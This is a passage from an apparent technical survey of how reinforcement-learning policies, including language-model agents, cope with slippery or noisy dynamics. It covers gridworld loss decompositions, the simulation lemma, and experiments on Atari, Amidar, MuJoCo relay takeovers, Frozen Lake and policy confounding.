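The calculation assumes that pushes are independent, that $q$ is the same everywhere, that no further push interrupts a recovery, and that a failed recovery is final. All of these assumptions are wrong to some degree in real grids. A policy stuck against a wall may get free at the next slip, so a failed recovery is not always final. A single $q$ also poorly describes a policy that recovers easily from one side of its route but never from the other.

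### How the best route changes with noise and step cost

The grid that Nikulski and colleagues used for their comparison is an older textbook example of the balance between risk and delay. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, numbers the grid's four columns from the left and its three rows from the bottom. The agent starts at (1,1), a wall fills (2,2), and the episode ends at (4,3) with a reward of 1 or at (4,2) with a reward of −1. The reward is −0.04 per step in all other squares. With a total probability of 0.2, the agent moves to one side or the other instead of in the chosen direction.

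Without slips, the fixed sequence "up, up, right, right, right" solves the grid. With slips, it reaches the goal with probability 0.32776, according to the chapter. Nearly all of that is $0.8^5$, the chance that every move works. The rest is the chance that four slips in a row carry the agent around the other side of the wall and the last move then works. A policy that takes the same route but also heads for the goal from every other square, with no limit on the number of steps, succeeds with probability 0.97.

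At a step cost of 0.04, an agent at (3,1) should go left, back through the start and around the wall, although this takes seven moves and going up past the −1 square takes only three. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, calculates close values for the two actions, 0.651 for left and 0.632 for up, before subtracting the step cost.

The chapter keeps the slip probability at 0.2 and lists how the best policy depends on the cost of a step:

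| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 square |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the +1 square, including up from (3,1) |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round from (3,1), but accept a small risk elsewhere |
| Below 0.0221 | Take no risks at all |
| Negative (each step earns a reward) | Avoid both exits forever |

Six other policies are optimal in other ranges. Nikulski and colleagues say that when the step cost is above 0.2, the agent heads for the nearest exit, whatever that exit's reward. That doesn't fit the ranges in the chapter, under which an agent with a step cost of 0.3 still goes to the +1 square from everywhere on the grid.

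The policy that takes no risks avoids the −1 square the way an agent can avoid a hole on Frozen Lake. At (3,2), next to the −1 square, it pushes left against the wall until a slip moves it up or down, which takes five steps on average. An agent on the ledge could do the same and would never fall. But at $e = 0.2$ it would drift forward and backward with equal probability, and if a wall blocks the way back from the first cell, crossing all five cells would take 150 steps on average. With a penalty of 0.02 per step, it would lose an average of 3 points to reach a goal worth 1.

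Changing the slip probability at a fixed step cost of 0.04 also changes the best route. At (2,1), just right of the start, the best move changes from right to left at a slip probability of about 0.084. At (3,1), it changes from up to left only at about 0.175. Turning back adds two moves to the route from (2,1) and four from (3,1), so the longer detour is worthwhile only with more noise. Once the slip probability reaches 0.2, the best actions for clean dynamics are wrong at both squares.

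The discount factor also matters. In Swarthmore College's *Lab 5*, students vary it together with the noise and the step reward. One grid has a nearby exit worth 1, a distant exit worth 10 and a row of squares worth −10. The settings determine which exit the best policy chooses and whether its path runs past the dangerous row. So a policy's risk loss is specific to one combination of noise, rewards and discount, and can disappear if any of them changes.

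#### The three losses on this grid

Both routes around the wall take five moves from the start, so going up first and going right first both return 0.80 under clean dynamics. This is the only tie on the grid. With slips, a policy that goes up first and takes the best clean action everywhere else returns 0.691. One that goes right first instead returns 0.508, because its route passes the −1 square. The best policy under slips returns 0.705.

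*MDP*, Hahsler's set of worked examples in the programming language R, includes a third policy, which he made up by hand. It moves right along the top row and up from every other square. On the clean grid its return is also 0.80. But at (2,1) it moves up into the wall, and at (4,1), in the bottom right corner, it moves into the −1 square. In 1,000 simulated attempts with slips it averaged 0.699, against 0.737 for the optimal policy. Hahsler subtracts nothing for the final move, which adds 0.04 to every return. With the final move penalized as in the textbook, this policy's exact value is 0.672.

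| Tested policy | Return with slips | Unavoidable loss | Risk loss | Off-route loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up first, no clean mistakes | 0.691 | 0.095 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Right first, no clean mistakes | 0.508 | 0.095 | 0.197 | 0 |
| Hahsler's policy | 0.672 | 0.095 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

The policy with the two mistakes earns far more than the right-first policy, which has none. Ranking the three policies by their return under noise would be a poor way to judge which of them chooses correct actions across the grid.

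Hahsler also compared his policy with the optimal one from every square, and found a gap of 1.29 in the bottom right corner. To see why such a large error costs so little from the start, we can write the off-route loss as a sum over states:

$$J_e(C)-J_e(T)=\sum_s n_T(s)\,\bigl[v_C(s)-q_C(s,T(s))\bigr]$$

Here $n_T(s)$ is the average number of times the tested policy visits state $s$ per attempt, and the bracket is the return lost by taking its action there once and following $C$ afterwards. All these quantities are defined under the noisy dynamics.

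In the corner, the wrong move lowers the return by 1.10, but the agent arrives there only 0.007 times per attempt. At (2,1), pushing against the wall lowers the return by only 0.019 each time, but the agent does it 0.62 times per attempt. Pushing against the wall therefore contributes more to the off-route loss (0.0115) than the wrong move in the corner (0.0077). A small off-route loss means only that a policy's mistakes are small or rare at the tested noise level, not that it acts well in every state.

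### A general bound and its limits

It would be convenient to predict the largest possible drop from $e$ alone. A standard result, the simulation lemma, does this for any fixed policy. Suppose that the reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and depends only on the state and the chosen action, so that a slip affects future rewards but not the current one. Suppose also that $\gamma < 1$, and write the noisy dynamics as

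$$P_e=(1-e)P+eU$$

where $U$ is the distribution of the next state when a slip occurs. This covers uniform and sideways slips, whether or not the replacement may equal the chosen action.

Let $v_0(s)$ and $v_e(s)$ be the values of the policy without and with slips. The immediate rewards are the same and cancel. For the policy's action in $s$, this leaves

$$v_0(s)-v_e(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}P_e(s')\,\bigl[v_0(s')-v_e(s')\bigr]+\gamma e\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s')-U(s')\bigr]\,v_0(s')$$

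The first sum is an average of the same difference one step later, so it cannot exceed $D$, the largest difference over all states. In the second sum, all values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so replacing $P$ with $U$ changes their average by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

$$D\le\gamma D+\frac{\gamma eR_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D\le\frac{\gamma eR_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

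*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for any change in the dynamics, with an extra term for changes in the reward. That term matters if the agent is penalized for the action the environment executes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a version that weights the error in each state by how often the policy visits it, so slips in a room the policy never enters add nothing to the bound.

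With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the bound allows a loss of $990R_{\max}$. No policy can have a return above $100R_{\max}$, so the bound is uninformative here. At this discount factor, it is informative only when $e$ is below about 0.01.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the problem to the recursion in the proof. It allows a fresh error of size $e$ at every step, until the errors add up to more than the total probability. They tracked instead how much the distributions of states with and without the change still overlap. For slips, the argument is simple. The two processes behave identically until the first slip, and $t$ steps pass without one with probability $(1-e)^t$. Even if the policy earns nothing after its first slip, it loses at most

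$$R_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)}\right]$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, this bound is about $50R_{\max}$, half the older bound. At $e = 0.1$, it is about $91R_{\max}$, which still leaves the policy some return.

Lobel and Parr found an environment that reaches this bound, so no tighter bound is possible using $e$ and $\gamma$ alone. In that environment, the agent earns 1 per step until an error moves it to a second state, where it earns nothing forever. This is very similar to a fall that ends the episode. Any sharper prediction has to use the environment's layout, such as whether there is a ledge and where.

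They also bounded the loss from following a policy that is optimal for the wrong dynamics. This loss is at most twice the bound for a fixed policy. Applied to slips, the result limits the risk loss, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$ the limit again exceeds the largest possible return. The bound for a fixed policy also cannot separate the causes, because it is the same for a policy that recovers perfectly and for one that cannot recover once it leaves its route.

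### What a drop in return can show

On the earlier 20-step route, a policy with $q = 0.5$ succeeds 36% of the time, and it fails because it hasn't learned how to get back to the route. On a different 20-step route, along a cliff, each step carries a 5% chance of a fatal fall and every other slip is harmless. A policy that takes the best clean action in every state succeeds there with probability $0.95^{20}$, which is also 36%. More training on the clean dynamics would not help this policy, because it already acts optimally under them.

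Comparing the return with that of a random policy doesn't settle the matter either, because a policy that is optimal under the original dynamics can do worse than random when they change. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a single decision. One action leads to a state worth 1 with probability, say, 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth −1, while the other leads to either state with equal probability. The optimal policy takes the first action and earns 0.2 on average. If a change in the dynamics lowers the 0.6 to 0.4, the same policy earns −0.2 on average, while a policy that picks at random earns −0.1. Unlike random slips, the change in this example targets the better action.

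Very high noise can also make a bad policy look good. *Bad-Policy Density* (2021) measures how many of a task's policies fall below a given value. It varied the slip probability on the Russell and Norvig grid from 0 to 1, using inclusive uniform replacement. As slips became more common, more policies counted as good, because random moves eventually carry even a poor policy to the goal. At a slip probability of 1, every policy has the same return, so the risk loss and the off-route loss are both zero and the whole drop in return is unavoidable.

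A drop in return shows only that slips lower the policy's return in this environment at this noise level. To attribute the drop to the fact that the policy hasn't learned how to act in off-route states, we need the returns of $N$ and $C$ under the same noise, or a separate test that starts the policy in those states.

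## What happens when trained agents are pushed off their route

Much of the early evidence comes from Atari games. The extreme case is the Brute, which replays memorised action sequences.

### Memorised sequences in Atari games

The Brute stores a tree in which each node is a history, the full list of actions, screens and rewards since the game began. Each action leads to a new node with a longer history, so the same screen can appear at many nodes. On the cliff grid, an agent that goes up from the start ends on the same square as one that goes up and then bumps into the left wall. The Brute would store these histories as separate nodes, and its experience at one would not help it at the other.

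The algorithm builds the tree one game at a time:

1. From the root, it follows the actions with the highest value estimates and occasionally picks a random action instead.
2. It adds every new history to the tree, along with the reward received.
3. When the game ends, it works backwards from the last node to the root. It sets the estimate for each action on the path to the reward plus the best estimate at the next node. Actions it has never tried count as minus infinity.
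4. In the next game, it again follows the best sequence found so far.

In a deterministic game, one try shows what an action does at a given node. Each estimate is a lower bound on the best possible score, because the Brute already has a sequence that reaches the estimated score. It takes random actions less often at nodes it has visited many times, so its exploration shifts towards the later parts of the best sequence. An earlier study, which Machado and colleagues cite, scored the Brute under a different protocol and found that it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 Atari games.

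For games with sticky actions, the Brute also counts how often each action led to each outcome, but this helps little. If a repeated action changes what appears on the screen, the game enters a different history, often one that isn't in the tree. Every action there has an estimate of minus infinity, so the Brute picks one at random. With a stickiness of 0.25, a sequence with 20 changes of action has only a 0.3% chance of playing out without any delay.

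Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with a version of SARSA that uses hand-designed features, such as the relative positions of coloured shapes on the screen. Each agent played for 50 million frames, and its score is its average over its last 100 games.

| Game | Brute, clean | Brute, sticky | SARSA, clean | SARSA, sticky | DQN, clean | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
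| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute has the highest score without noise and the lowest with it. SARSA keeps at least 80% of its score in every game, and DQN keeps at least 89%.

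The agents in the sticky columns also learned under sticky actions, so these results don't test frozen policies. A DQN agent trained in the deterministic version might lose much more if sticky actions were switched on afterwards. A frozen Brute would have no basis for choosing actions after the first unfamiliar screen.

A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, whose results Machado and colleagues reproduce, comes closer to the frozen test. Hausknecht and Stone used HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. They evolved one group of agents in deterministic games, where the agents could succeed by memorising, and another group with some random perturbations. They then evaluated both groups on 61 games with increasing amounts of three kinds of noise: idle actions at the start, random actions during play, and repeats of the previous action. The memorising agents did better without noise,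 but even mild noise of several kinds lowered their scores significantly. The other group was more robust. The results are box plots of normalised scores across all the games, so they don't show how much any one agent lost in a particular game.

### Starting an agent where it does not usually go

An agent's performance in a noisy game depends on both how often it leaves its route and how well it plays afterward. Witty and colleagues separated these factors by placing trained agents in unfamiliar states and letting them play without further interference.

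They set a standard of good performance for each of their three groups of states: on-policy, off-policy (the off-route states) and unreachable. In the on-policy states, an agent has to meet two conditions:

$$|\hat v(s)-v_\pi(s)|<\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad v_*(s)-v_\pi(s)<\beta$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the agent's estimate of its future return, $v_\pi(s)$ is the return it gets on average, and $v_*(s)$ is the best possible return. So the agent must predict its return accurately and play nearly as well as possible. In the other two groups, the same conditions apply to every action, including those the agent would not choose.

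The test game was Amidar, in which a player moves along a grid of lines and earns points the first time it covers each segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own version that let them edit the board and move the characters. They trained an improved form of DQN on screen images from this version until the agent's training reward levelled off, after about 50 million actions.

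They produced off-route states in three ways:

- **Random actions.** The agent played normally for between 100 and 900 steps, took 10 or 20 random actions and then resumed play.
- **Human starts.** Four people played 30 games each. The agent took over at nine points in each of 75 long action sequences from these games.
- **Agent swaps.** The agent took over in the middle of a game from another trained agent, whose network or training differed from its own.

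Slips could lead to any of these states, but the states are not a representative sample of what slips produce. At an inclusive slip probability of 0.2, ten slips in a row happen about once in ten million tries. A human player may also have covered a completely different part of the board. The tests therefore show what an agent does after a large displacement, but slips mostly cause small ones.

In normal play, the agent's value estimates were close to its actual returns, and the errors averaged about zero. In off-route states, its estimates were consistently higher than the reward it received. The agent collected less reward in experiments where it overestimated more. This relationship is partly due to the scaling, since Witty and colleagues divided each overestimate by the reward collected, so a lower reward makes the scaled error larger. An overestimate also does not by itself lead to a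 bad move.

The researchers also tested unreachable states, which no sequence of slips could produce, by changing the board before play began. They removed or shifted enemies, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already covered, or moved the player's starting position. The agent again overestimated its future reward, and its errors were larger and its games shorter than in the off-route tests. In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut its reward by a factor of about ten, even though this brought it closer to finishing the level. After changes to the segments or the starting position, the agent often stood still until an enemy reached it.

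These changed boards were not much harder to play. Agents that trained with some segments already covered earned 77% as much as the original agent earned on the normal board, and agents that trained from random starting positions earned 90%. The original agent therefore failed there mostly because it did not generalise. Witty and colleagues did not train comparison agents for the off-route states, so some of the loss there could come from positions that are hard for any player.

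An agent that took 50 random actions at the start of every training episode outperformed the original in every condition. It earned nearly twice the original's reward after human starts and on all the changed boards. When one enemy started further along its track, this agent did almost as well as one trained on that change alone. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped on the changed boards. Training until rewards levelled off led to slightly worse performance there than stopping earlier.

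### Taking over from another agent

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) turns the agent swap into a systematic relay test, using simulated robots that have to keep moving without falling over. One agent runs 200 episodes, and the experimenters keep the 100 with the highest returns. They sample five states from each episode, and a different agent takes over from each of those states. The new agent fails if the simulator ends the episode early, usually because the robot has fallen.

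Because these states come from successful runs, at least one policy can continue from each of them. This avoids a problem with random actions, which may put an agent in a position from which no policy could recover.

For each of four robots, Lan and colleagues trained ten agents per algorithm that differed only in their random seeds. The algorithms included PPO and two off-policy methods for continuous actions, SAC and TD3. In the table, "own" is the failure rate when agents continue from their own states, and "takeover" is the rate when they continue from the states of other agents trained with the same algorithm.

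| Robot | SAC own | SAC takeover | TD3 own | TD3 takeover | PPO own | PPO takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 60.5% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.3% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.5% | 19.8% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The results depend heavily on the robot. The four-legged Ant rarely falls, whatever state it starts in. The two-legged Humanoid falls easily, and each agent had learned its own way to keep it upright, usually by holding the upper body in a fixed posture. An agent that takes over from another has to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its own without losing balance. Failure rates also vary widely between agents. For SAC on the Humanoid, the standard deviation is 33.9 percentage points, so some agents must have had low failure rates.

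Lan and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO designed to withstand small errors in what the agent observes. On the Humanoid, it failed in 77.0% of takeovers from other agents trained the same way, hardly better than ordinary PPO, so training for observation noise did little to help it continue from unfamiliar positions.

These numbers don't measure how often agents fail under slippage, because a slip changes one action, while a takeover changes the robot's posture, speed and gait all at once. An agent that fails most takeovers might still recover from an occasional wrong movement of one joint.

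The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted failure. On the Humanoid, the estimates averaged about 590 in an agent's own states. In states from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. Witty's Amidar agent overestimated the value of unfamiliar states, which is consistent with this result because an estimate can be lower in a dangerous state and still be too high.

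The remedy was again more varied starting states. Lan and colleagues first started most of the SAC agents' training episodes from states that other trained agents had visited. With one helper agent, the failure rate in takeovers from other SAC agents on the Humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to the helper's way of running. With eight helpers, it fell to 11.4%. Training so many extra agents takes a lot of computation, so they then had each agent restart from its own earlier states. Before each restart, the algorithm drew five promising old states and picked the one with the lowest current value estimate. The failure rate fell to 5.8%, and the average return in ordinary episodes rose slightly, from 5,650 to 5,899.

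### Language models on slippery ice

Several recent tests use language models as policies. A program describes the state in text, and the model outputs a move, which the program passes to the environment. The usual environment is Frozen Lake, where only a third of moves go in the chosen direction at the default slip setting.

In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein ran a test close to the frozen-policy design. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 × 4 maps without slipping, then evaluated it both without and with slipping. Its average score over eight training runs was 0.573 without slipping and 0.227 with it. A 72-billion-parameter model with no training on the task dropped from 0.38 to 0.094.

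Reaching the goal adds 1 to the score and each invalid answer subtracts 0.5, so these scores are not success rates. The prompt also describes the rules of the environment, so the model may receive information about slipping that an ordinary policy would not get.

Slips can also raise the score. Dilkes and colleagues trained other copies of the model on the game Snake and tested them on Frozen Lake, where they averaged 0.054 without slips and 0.131 with them. A slip can free an agent that keeps pushing against a wall, or end an episode in a hole before the agent gives more invalid answers.

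Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, tested a PPO agent on 6 × 6 maps it had not trained on. Its average reward was 0.93 without slips and 0.64 with them. A language model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.47 in both conditions. They also tested a hybrid, in which the language model proposes plans and a simulation checks them before the agent commits to one. Its reward fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. The paper doesn't specify whether PPO trained with slips, so the PPO agent's drop in reward may not come from a change in dynamics.

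The hybrid's result with slips is also hard to reconcile with the default slip rule. Crossing a 6 × 6 map from corner to corner takes at least ten moves, yet the hybrid's episodes averaged 9.5 steps with a success rate of 93%, so its successful runs must have lost almost no steps to slipping. At the default setting, an agent would often slip backwards along its route and need many more steps. The hybrid's reward, episode length and standard deviations with slips are identical to PPO's without them. The slips may have been much milder than the default, or the table may contain a copying error.

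### Bad moves or a failure to allow for slips?

A model that plays well off its route can still succeed much less often on slippery ice. On the standard 4 × 4 map, with no step limit and no discount, the best clean-optimal policy takes a shortest safe path from every square but reaches the goal only 4.5% of the time. The noise-optimal policy reaches it with probability 14/17, or about 82%.

This happens because the clean-optimal policy keeps choosing moves that risk a slip into a hole. On the square below the start, it chooses "down". A slip to the right drops it into a hole, so it is as likely to fall as to make progress. It faces the same odds on the next square down. The noise-optimal policy chooses "left" on the first of these squares and "up" on the second, and cannot fall from either.

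The clean-optimal policy loses about 0.96 in total, of which 0.18 is unavoidable and 0.78 is risk loss. Its off-route loss is zero because it makes no mistakes under clean dynamics anywhere on the map. An agent could therefore lose nearly all of its return on this map even if it had learned the slip-free version perfectly.

The point-mass experiment in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* shows the same pattern. The planner that ignored slips never reached the goal, but almost all of its failures were avoidable, since a learner trained with slips reached the goal in 98.5% of episodes.

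Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, asked five small language models for a move in every square they could reach on the standard map. A program then computed the exact probability that each model would eventually fall into a hole. The probability was between 0.96 and 0.98 for four of the models. The clean-optimal policy falls with probability 0.955, so these results alone don't show whether a model follows the safe shortest paths or chooses badly.

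For the fifth model, Mistral 7B, the probability was zero. It could reach only four squares, too few to include the goal. The number of possible transitions between those squares matches a policy that always chooses "up" in the top row, which leaves the agent drifting from side to side forever. A DQN agent fell with probability 0.18, the same as the noise-optimal policy to two decimal places. Gross and colleagues did not test the models without slips, so their experiment doesn't measure how much slipping worsens performance.

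In a later study, *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) examined the individual moves of Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. They told it the slip probabilities and had it play 500 episodes on random 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 maps.

| Policy | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Optimal under slips | 74.8% |
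| Jev | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.4% |
| Uniformly random | 6.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4.2% |

Jev succeeded in 25.6% of episodes on the small maps and 1.2% on the large ones. It chose to move left or up, away from the goal, only twice in 4,354 decisions. Left or up was optimal in about half of all 4,354 decisions, often along a wall where no slip could lead into a hole.

Deußer and colleagues also asked Jev for one move at each of 500 fixed positions, to separate single decisions from the effects of earlier mistakes. It chose a correct move in 83.8% of positions without slipping and 32.0% with slipping. Without slipping, a move counted as correct if it was the first step of a shortest safe path, whereas with slipping it had to maximise the chance of reaching the goal.

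A scripted planner that ignored slips chose correctly in 31.2% of the slippery positions, almost the same share as Jev. This supports the view that Jev mostly picked moves suited to ice without slips. Jev had not trained on these maps, so it had no nominal route, and the result can't be explained by a lack of experience with positions just off one.

Deußer and colleagues then reworded the request. Advising Jev to prefer moves that could not land it in a hole, even if they led away from the goal, did not solve the problem. Its performance improved greatly only when each option listed the squares where the move could end and the probability of each. Jev could compare risks when the request stated them, but it did not calculate them from the rules and the map.

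## How a policy comes to ignore what it needs off its route

A policy can fail off its route even if it once acted correctly there. As training goes on, the policy settles on a few routes, and some of the information it receives becomes redundant. It can then stop using that information without losing return, until something pushes it off those routes. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, attribute this to policy confounding, in which the policy's habits create a correlation that lets it ignore information it would need elsewhere.

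### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that marks the correct goal. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 point for reaching the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its network receives a stack of past observations, so the agent can remember the signal.

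An agent that moves at random has to remember the signal until the end, but a trained agent may not need to. Suppose it always goes up first after a green signal and down first after a purple one, then takes the shortest path to the goal, and the two routes never meet. From the second step onward, its location identifies the correct goal, so the policy can ignore the signal after the first move and still earn the highest possible return.

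To test this, Suau and colleagues added ice in the middle of the maze. The ice moves an agent from the upper route to the lower one, or the other way round. An agent that saw a green signal then ends up on the purple route. If it relies only on its location, it continues to the purple goal and loses a point. Agents trained with PPO on the maze without ice often failed this way.

### Which information a policy can drop

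Suau and colleagues describe the effect using state representations. A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the state's variables and drops the rest. In the T-Maze, the state is the full history of observations and actions, but only the signal $x_0$ and the current location $l_t$ matter.

A representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to predict the reward and the next value of the representation, in every state and for every action. Formally, for every state $s$, action $a$ and value $z$ of the representation,

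$$R(s,a)=R(\Phi(s),a),\qquad \sum_{s':\,\Phi(s')=z}P(s'\mid s,a)=\Pr(z\mid\Phi(s),a)$$

The left-hand sides use the full state, and the right-hand sides use only what $\Phi$ keeps. In the T-Maze, signal and location together are Markov. They are also minimal, because dropping either one breaks one of the conditions. Without the signal, for example, nobody could predict whether reaching the green goal will earn a point or lose one.

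A representation is $\pi$-Markov if the same conditions hold in the states that policy $\pi$ visits and for the actions it takes there. This requirement is much weaker. For example, a policy that never moves needs no information, because its location and reward never change. Under the two-route policy, location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the second step onward.

The definition of confounding compares observing an agent in a situation with putting it there. It borrows the do-operator from causal inference, where $\mathrm{do}(X)$ means that an experimenter sets $X$ instead of waiting for it to occur. Here, $\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s))$ covers every state with the same value of $\Phi$, whether or not the policy visits it. The policy confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state, action and $z$,

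$$R^\pi(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)\quad\text{or}\quad \Pr{}^{\pi}(z\mid\Phi(s),a)\neq \Pr{}^{\pi}(z\mid\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

The two-route policy always earns a point when it reaches the green goal. If an experimenter places an agent there instead, the reward is 1 or −1, depending on the signal the agent saw.

A theorem connects these definitions. Take a minimal Markov representation, and suppose that a $\pi$-Markov representation uses only some of its variables in at least one state. Then the policy confounds the smaller representation. The proof is by contradiction, and in the T-Maze it runs as follows:

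1. Suppose that the policy does not confound location. Placing an agent at the green goal must then give the same reward as the policy's own visits, which is 1, whatever signal the agent saw.
2. The same must hold at every location and for every action. Location alone would then predict all rewards and transitions, so it would be Markov.
3. But signal and location are minimal, so location alone cannot be Markov. An agent that saw a purple signal loses a point at the green goal.

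The theorem does not imply that a learning algorithm will find the smaller representation, or that using it will lower the return. On the cliff grid, from the second column onward, the nominal route goes right until the last column and then down, so a policy could choose its actions there from the column alone and ignore the row. This is confounding by the definition above, because moving down loses 100 points on the row above the cliff and 1 point higher up. But if a slip pushes the agent up a row, this policy still takes a shortest path to the goal. Confounding lowers the return only if the dropped variable affects which action the policy should take.

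Confounding can also make an otherwise useless variable useful. If the agent always starts in the same place and nothing disturbs it, the number of steps taken gives its location. A policy can then choose each move from the step count, which amounts to replaying a memorised sequence.

Dropping variables helps when memory is scarce. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained agents to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible trail along the shortest path. An agent with 16 weights per action earned more reward with the trail than one with 64 did without it. In the T-Maze, the agent's location similarly saves memory, but it carries information about the signal only while the agent stays on its usual routes.

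### PPO and DQN on three grids

Suau and colleagues tested the idea on the T-Maze and two other grids, each with a normal version for training and a changed version for testing.

| Grid | Task | What the policy can ignore on its route | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Reach the goal that matches the signal | The signal, after the first move | Ice moves the agent to the other route |
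| Key2Door | Fetch a key at one end of a corridor, then open a door at the other | Whether it has fetched the key, once it is on its way to the door | The agent starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Cross a grid with two rows to reach a goal | Its row | A sign forces the agent into the bottom row |

In Diversion, the agent always sees both its row and its column, so poor memory cannot explain a failure there.

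They trained PPO and DQN agents with small neural networks, using 10 random seeds, and tested them on the training and test versions throughout training. On all three grids, PPO's return on the test version rose and then fell as the agent settled on one route, while its return on the training version stayed high. DQN still performed optimally on both versions long after it had converged.

PPO's early rise shows that its policies could at some point cope with the changed version, at least partly. DQN's results show that a policy trained without the changes can handle them. PPO's later drop therefore comes mainly from losing the ability to act well off its usual route.

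The researchers also checked whether PPO ignored the signal in the T-Maze. They gave the network the same stack of observations twice, with the signal's colour switched the second time, and measured how much its action probabilities changed. The signal had almost no effect in the untrained network. After 10,000 steps, it had a strong effect in the top right of the maze, but that effect was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000. The effect grew at the start of the maze, where the agent chooses its route.

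#### The size of the replay buffer

DQN and PPO differ in many ways, so comparing them does not show which difference protects DQN. A second experiment changed only the size of DQN's replay buffer. DQN held up in the icy maze with a buffer of 100,000 transitions, but its return there declined during training with a buffer of 10,000. The other two grids gave similar results.

The exploration schedule explains why. The probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0 over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer therefore held only transitions from greedy play, most of them from the agent's preferred routes. The large buffer still held all the early exploration after 100,000 steps. When the researchers kept the probability of a random action at 0.1 instead of letting it fall to 0, even the small buffer was enough in the T-Maze.

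These sizes are small by current standards. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) notes that widely used implementations of popular algorithms keep the latest million transitions. But a million transitions cover only the last tenth of a run of 10 million steps, just as 10,000 cover the last tenth of a run of 100,000. A buffer of any fixed size protects the policy less as training gets longer, unless the agent keeps exploring.

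#### Overriding 20% of actions

PPO has no such buffer, so Suau and colleagues added noise to its training environment instead. With probability 0.2, a random action replaced the one the agent chose. They do not specify whether the random action could be the same as the chosen one. With this noise, PPO's test return no longer fell in the T-Maze or Diversion, but the noise did not help in Key2Door.

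Figures in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) suggest a reason. In Suau's version of Key2Door, the agent starts close to the key, can move left or right, and sees whether it has the key. If it makes the best move with probability 0.8, it lacks the key on only about 0.3% of its visits to the square next to the door. At 0.9, the share rounds to zero. With two moves, overriding 20% of an optimal policy's actions means the agent makes the best move with probability 0.9 if the replacement can equal the chosen action and 0.8 if it can't. Either way, the agent almost never experiences the situation it faces in the test.

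In the T-Maze, a single slip on the first move can put the agent on the wrong route. With four available moves and a random replacement that may match the chosen one, this happens in 5% of attempts. Under this noise, the agent's location and the signal regularly disagree. The amount of noise therefore matters less than whether it produces combinations of location and signal that don't occur on the policy's usual route.

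### A weakness in how PPO weights rare cases

Suau's later study also proposes a remedy. PPO weights each action by its advantage over the policy's average. Suppose the representation contains only the agent's location, and the policy makes the best move with probability 0.9. Next to the door, the average value is 0.994, because the agent nearly always has the key. Moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so its advantage is 0.006 with the key and −0.994 without it. The rare move without the key therefore changes the network much more than the common move with it.

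If PPO used raw action values instead, the two cases would have weights of 1 and 0. The common case would reinforce "right" every time, and the rare mistake would have no effect. With unlimited data, both methods would give the same average update, but real batches are small, and many contain no rare cases.

Suau derives the general relationship:

$$A_\Phi^\pi(s,a)=\bigl(1-P^\pi(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q^\pi(s,a)-\tilde Q\bigr)$$

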